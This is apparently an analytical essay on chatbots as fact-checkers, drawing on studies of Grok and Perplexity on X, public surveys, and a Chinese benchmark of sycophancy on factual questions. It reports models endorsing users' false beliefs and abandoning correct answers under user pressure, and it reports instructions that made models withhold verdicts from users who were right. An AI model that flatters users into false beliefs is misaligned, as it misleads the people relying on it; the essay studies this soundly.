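Newer chatbots have done better. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) studied fact-checking on the social network X, where users can tag a chatbot in a reply to any post. Most tag Grok, X's own assistant, or Perplexity, an AI search tool. Between February and September 2025, the two received 1,671,841 requests in English to check a post, or 7.6% of all their interactions. According to Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, "@grok is this true" was the most common message to Grok in its first six months on X.

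In a preregistered experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that reading the chatbots' fact checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact checks do in other studies. Republicans and Democrats responded differently to a check when they knew it came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity.

The verdicts were less reliable than that result might suggest. On posts that both chatbots had rated, they agreed 52.6% of the time, and in 13.6% of cases one rated the post true and the other false. On 100 posts that human fact-checkers also rated, Grok agreed with them 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0% of the time. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) cites a later version of the study that used 188 posts. In that version, Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the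 time, almost as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other (59.3%). Evidently many of the posts people ask about have no verdict that everyone would accept.

Most posts that users ask Grok about would otherwise get no check at all. Wack and Warren followed 29,294 posts that users asked Grok about in January and February 2026. Only 3.3% received a visible Community Note, a correction that volunteers write and rate. Grok typically replied within a minute, while the typical visible note appeared more than seven hours after the first question to Grok. Volunteers may also be losing interest. Indicator describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, which found that people wrote and rated fewer notes in the three months after Grok's launch than expected from the earlier trend.

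### How many people check claims with chatbots

About half of American adults now use chatbots, and 42% use them to search for information, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). Far fewer use them to check political claims. In October 2026, 8% of adults were using chatbots for information about the midterm elections, according to Pew's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026). Of those, 71%, or about 6% of all adults, were checking the accuracy of things they had heard or read elsewhere.

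International surveys give similarly modest figures. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that 10% of people use chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, and that a third of these users ask how reliable a source is. In the previous year's survey, Press Gazette reported, 9% of people said they would use a chatbot to check something they suspected was false, compared with 38% who would turn to a news source they trusted.

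These surveys count people who set out to check something. They leave out people who mention a false belief while asking for something else, such as someone who asks for brain exercises and says that we use only ten percent of our brains. Those people also need a correction. Nobody seems to have counted such conversations, which could easily outnumber deliberate checks.

### From debunking experiments to public fact-checkers

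An optimist could argue that debunking dialogues lower false beliefs, that hundreds of millions of people now have a chatbot, and that the public's false beliefs should therefore fall as people use it. The conclusion follows only if ordinary use resembles the experiments in four ways:

1. The assistant corrects a false claim without special instructions.
2. It knows that the claim is false.
3. It keeps its position when the user argues back.
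4. People who hold the belief ask about it, and stay for the answer.

The 2024 conspiracy experiment met all of these conditions by design. The researchers instructed the chatbot to argue against each participant's belief, so it had to correct the claim and couldn't give way. It didn't need to know whether a theory was false, because it argued against whatever theory the participant named, true or false. The researchers also recruited the believers and paid them to take part. The experiment tested only what happens once all of these conditions hold.

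#### Correcting without instructions

*Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (Liu, Li and colleagues, September 2026) measured how often three Chinese models endorse a user's false factual belief. The researchers took 12,165 yes-or-no questions from real Chinese web searches. They asked the models each question with no opinion attached, then again with a sentence such as "I think the answer is Yes." The models had to reply with yes, no or uncertain. Each model answered both with and without first working through intermediate reasoning steps.

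| Model | Wrong answers, no belief stated | Wrong answers, user states a false belief |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | 20.6% | 26.8% |
| Qwen-Plus, reasoning | 29.3% | 41.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 21.0% | 22.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 19.9% | 26.9% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite | 12.5% | 21.6% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, reasoning | 21.1% | 31.1% |

When a question has only two possible answers, a model that gives a mistaken user the wrong answer endorses the user's false belief. The models did this in 22% to 41% of their replies. The user's opinion accounted for between 1 and 12 percentage points of that, and the models would have got the rest wrong without it. Users can't tell the two kinds of error apart, but the errors need different remedies, because making a model less susceptible to users' opinions won't fix the errors it would make anyway.

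The test favoured correction in one respect, because its prompt called the model a fact-checking assistant and asked it a direct question. In NPR's tests of foreign propaganda, chatbots debunked the false stories about three quarters of the time. Neither set of tests covers users who mention a claim in passing, which gives the model much less reason to comment on it. The first premise therefore holds most of the time for people who ask about a claim, but is uncertain for people who don't.

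#### Knowing that the claim is false

When the prompt contained no opinion, the Chinese models answered between 44% and 63% of the questions correctly and often gave uncertain answers. When they answered yes or no, they were right 68% to 78% of the time. Liu and colleagues allowed no web searches or explanations, so an ordinary assistant with a search tool may well do better.

Searching doesn't solve the problem by itself, though. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 recent models on more than 6,000 claims that the American fact-checking site PolitiFact had already rated. They concluded that models need curated context even when they can reason and search the web. Each model had to choose among six labels, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", which is harder than telling true from false (Stanford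 Cyber Policy Center, *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*). Still, political claims are often half true, so users who ask about them need those finer distinctions.

The second premise probably holds best for the beliefs in the debunking experiments, because training data includes a great deal about the moon landings and the World Trade Center. Models are least likely to give the right answer when a claim is new, local or obscure, which is also when users have the fewest other ways to check it.

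#### Keeping to the answer

A default GPT-5.4-mini finished with the right answer only 59.6% of the time under repeated pressure from Naveed and Fain's simulated user. In the Chinese study, a single sentence of opinion was sometimes enough to change a correct answer. When DeepSeek answered without reasoning, 12.1% of its correct answers became wrong once the user stated a false belief, and another 18.4% became uncertain.

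Reasoning made all three models less likely to switch from a correct answer to an uncertain one. But when they had been uncertain to begin with, it made them more likely to side with the user's false belief, which Qwen did in 56.1% of such cases. Perhaps a model that reasons before answering treats the user's opinion as evidence when it has little other evidence.

The people who most need correcting may also be the most insistent. *AI is so sycophantic there's a Reddit channel called 'AITA'* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes Daniel Khashabi, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University: "The more emphatic you are, the more sycophantic the model is." If he is right, a chatbot is more likely to correct someone who says they once read about the ten percent figure than someone who insists on it.

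Much of this problem does not arise when people ask Grok to check posts on X. The user is usually asking about a stranger's post and often suspects it is wrong, so Grok can call it false without contradicting the user.

#### Believers who ask, and stay

The drawback on X is that the people who ask Grok are mostly doubters. Someone convinced by a false post has little reason to tag Grok beneath it. Wack and Warren used an AI classifier, which labeled 24.4% of the requests as rhetorical or containing no question. They didn't observe whether anyone accepted Grok's answers.

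In the headline experiment, some people could press a button to see ChatGPT's checks. About half of them looked at nearly all the checks, and the rest looked at only a handful. When people chose to see a check, they were 29 percentage points more likely to believe a false headline, even though ChatGPT had called it false. DeVerna and colleagues warn that this doesn't show the checks caused the belief, since people chose which ones to open. They may have opened checks on headlines they already found plausible and then ignored the verdict.

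Chatbot users are also more likely than non-users to trust news from chatbots. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 44% of users did, compared with 17% of non-users. On X, people who asked Grok for fact checks were more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while those who asked Perplexity were more likely to be Democrats. People may be choosing a chatbot they expect to like, and anyone who dislikes one chatbot's verdict can ask the other.

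The debunking dialogues worked by giving reasons, so it matters whether users stay for the answer. The typical exchange on X is one question and one short reply. Wack and Warren found that 30.4% of Grok's answers named or linked to a source, 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 9.8% gave a verdict without evidence. Fewer than half of people who get news from chatbots say they often click through to the original source.

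The fourth premise therefore fails for many committed believers. It is more plausible for people who have heard a claim and aren't sure about it, like the participants in the bunking experiments.

### How much agreement would cancel the corrections

If an assistant corrects some users and affirms others, the two effects move average belief in opposite directions. A rough calculation shows where they would balance, but it is only an illustration because no experiment has measured these effects for a default assistant.

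Suppose that each affirming reply raises belief in a false claim by 13.6 points and each correction lowers it by 12.1, the changes that the promoting and debunking dialogues produced in the first bunking experiment. If *a* is the share of replies that affirm and all the others correct, the average change is:

13.6 × *a* − 12.1 × (1 − *a*)

This equals zero when *a* is 12.1 / (13.6 + 12.1), or about 47%. Average belief in the false claim rises if the assistant affirms it more often than that and falls if less often. In the experiment where both chatbots had to use accurate claims, promotion raised belief by 4.8 points and debunking lowered it by 11.2, which makes the break-even rate 70%.

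Excluding uncertain answers, the Chinese models endorsed a user's false belief in 32% to 42% of their replies, which is below both thresholds. But agreement at these rates would still cancel much of the benefit of correction. An assistant that always corrected false beliefs would lower average belief by 12.1 points. One that endorsed them 32% of the time would lower it by only 3.9 points, and one that endorsed them 42% of the time by about 1.3. With the smaller effects from the accurate dialogues, agreement would still cancel roughly half of the possible reduction.

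The average would also obscure the difference between two groups of users. At a rate of 32%, about a third of users would become 13.6 points more convinced of something false, with no sign that they were in that group.

The most doubtful assumption is that mere agreement changes people's beliefs as much as a chatbot instructed to persuade them. A few approving words probably have far less effect. If agreement raised belief by only half as much, 6.8 points, the threshold would rise from 47% to 64%. But a default assistant's correction may also be weaker than a debunking dialogue. In the experiment on antisemitic theories, the message without evidence lowered belief by only about 4 points. If agreement raised belief by 6.8 points and correction lowered it by 4, the threshold would fall to 37%, within the range of the Chinese models.

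The estimate makes several other assumptions:

- The users start out unsure, as the participants did. Affirming someone who is already convinced changes the average very little and mainly costs them a correction.
- Affirmation falls on users at random. If emphatic users get more of it, the people with the strongest beliefs receive the fewest corrections.
- Evasive replies do nothing. The headline experiment suggests that they might raise belief slightly.
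- Each person has one conversation. The calculation ignores repeated agreement, later corrections from elsewhere, and any difference in how long the two effects last.
- Rates from one-word answers to search questions also apply to conversations about conspiracy theories. They may not, since models probably know the famous theories better.

### Telling the assistant to be accurate

Developers can instruct an assistant to put accuracy first. Doing so cut the effect of the promoting dialogues to about a third and raised GPT-5.4-mini's score under pressure to 81.9%. Users may like the assistant less, as they did in the experiments that compared agreement with disagreement, so a company has some reason not to give that instruction.

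An opposing worry is that an assistant quick to correct people will also correct those who are right. The Chinese study helps address this because Liu and colleagues gave the models true beliefs as well as false ones. They also repeated each question with an instruction to agree with the user's view only if it was factually correct, and to answer "uncertain" when the model lacked reliable information.

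| Model | Endorsed a false belief: without → with instruction | Confirmed a true belief: without → with instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | 26.8% → 26.0% | 57.0% → 55.9% |
| Qwen-Plus, reasoning | 41.4% → 33.5% | 71.0% → 64.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 22.1% → 15.8% | 48.1% → 44.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 26.9% → 22.8% | 63.9% → 57.2% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite | 21.6% → 12.3% | 52.7% → 42.5% |
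| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, reasoning | 31.1% → 31.5% | 73.1% → 69.5% |

The instruction reduced endorsement of false beliefs in five of the six settings, but it also made every model less likely to confirm a true one. DeepSeek and Doubao mostly became more hesitant. When run without reasoning, Doubao answered "uncertain" to 47.3% of users who were right, up from 31.8%. These two models didn't correct mistaken users any more often, so they mostly gave no verdict on the false beliefs they stopped endorsing. Only Qwen corrected mistaken users more often, but it also told more users who were right that they were wrong.

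Some of the lost confirmations had little value as fact checks, because the assistant was only repeating what the user already thought. With reasoning, Qwen answered 61.3% of the questions correctly when nobody stated a belief and 71.0% when the user stated the correct one. The user's statement accounted for the difference of about ten points.

### Turning the statement into a question

Another remedy is to rephrase the user's statement as a question, so that it no longer expresses a belief. O'Brien describes a working paper by Britain's AI Security Institute, which found that a chatbot is less likely to be sycophantic if it does this before answering. For example, "People use only ten percent of their brains" would become "Do people use only ten percent of their brains?" Users can also rephrase their statements themselves.

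The Chinese results suggest how much this could help. When a user states a belief, Qwen with reasoning agrees with 71.0% of true beliefs and 41.4% of false ones, so its agreement, like the half-honest adviser's, multiplies the odds that the user is right by only 1.7. When the user doesn't state the belief, the figures are 61.3% and 29.3%, and a matching answer multiplies the odds by 2.1. For Doubao without reasoning, the multiplier rises from 2.4 to 3.5. In all six settings, a matching answer raises the odds more when the user doesn't state the belief, even though the models confirm fewer true beliefs in five of the six.

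This does not fix ignorance, and it helps only when there is a recognisable claim to convert. It also seems to conflict with the debunking experiments, where the chatbot needed each person's reasons to answer them. An assistant could avoid this conflict by first checking the claim on its own, then reading the user's reasons when it writes the reply. None of these studies has tested whether that combination changes people's beliefs.

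### Separate tools that see only the claim

A separate checking tool isn't told what its user believes, so it can't adjust its answer to agree with them. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) evaluated one that wrote Community Notes on X for three months. The tool's instructions are to find the post, note whether the author is a parody account, read the comments, and search the web and X for sources that refute or confirm the claim. If it can't find enough evidence, it must return nothing, which avoids the vague "it is possible" replies from the headline experiment.

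Such tools depend on people seeking them out or on the platform showing their results, and most concentrate on falsehoods. X lets volunteers write notes saying that a post is accurate, but never shows those notes to ordinary users. Volunteers wrote 2,981 of them on the posts in Wack and Warren's sample. Across 39 professional fact-checking organisations, only about 8% of verdicts were "true".

People doubt true claims about as often as false ones, at least on X. Of the 19,042 posts that Grok called either true or false, it called 51.4% true. Grok's verdicts may be wrong, although Perplexity agreed with roughly four in five of them in a sample. An assistant that answered "false" to every request would therefore mislead about half the people who asked. People do believe such verdicts, as they did when ChatGPT wrongly called true headlines false.

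### When more correction does more harm

Whether a more corrective assistant helps on balance depends on how often its users are wrong. Suppose 1,000 people each state a belief to Qwen with reasoning, and 900 of them are right. At the rates found in the Chinese study, the instruction not to go along with the user would stop Qwen from endorsing about 8 of the 100 false beliefs, but would also lead it to contradict about 50 more of the 900 true ones. The instruction would reduce the total number of wrong answers only if more than about 41% of the beliefs were false.

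Turning the statement into a question does better by the same measure. It would stop Qwen from endorsing about 12 of the 100 false beliefs and lead it to contradict about 32 more people who were right, so it reduces wrong answers overall when more than about 23% of beliefs are false. The share of false claims among those people stop to check on X is probably above both thresholds. Among the things people mention to an assistant in passing, the share may be below both, and an assistant that challenged all of them would need to know much more than these models did.
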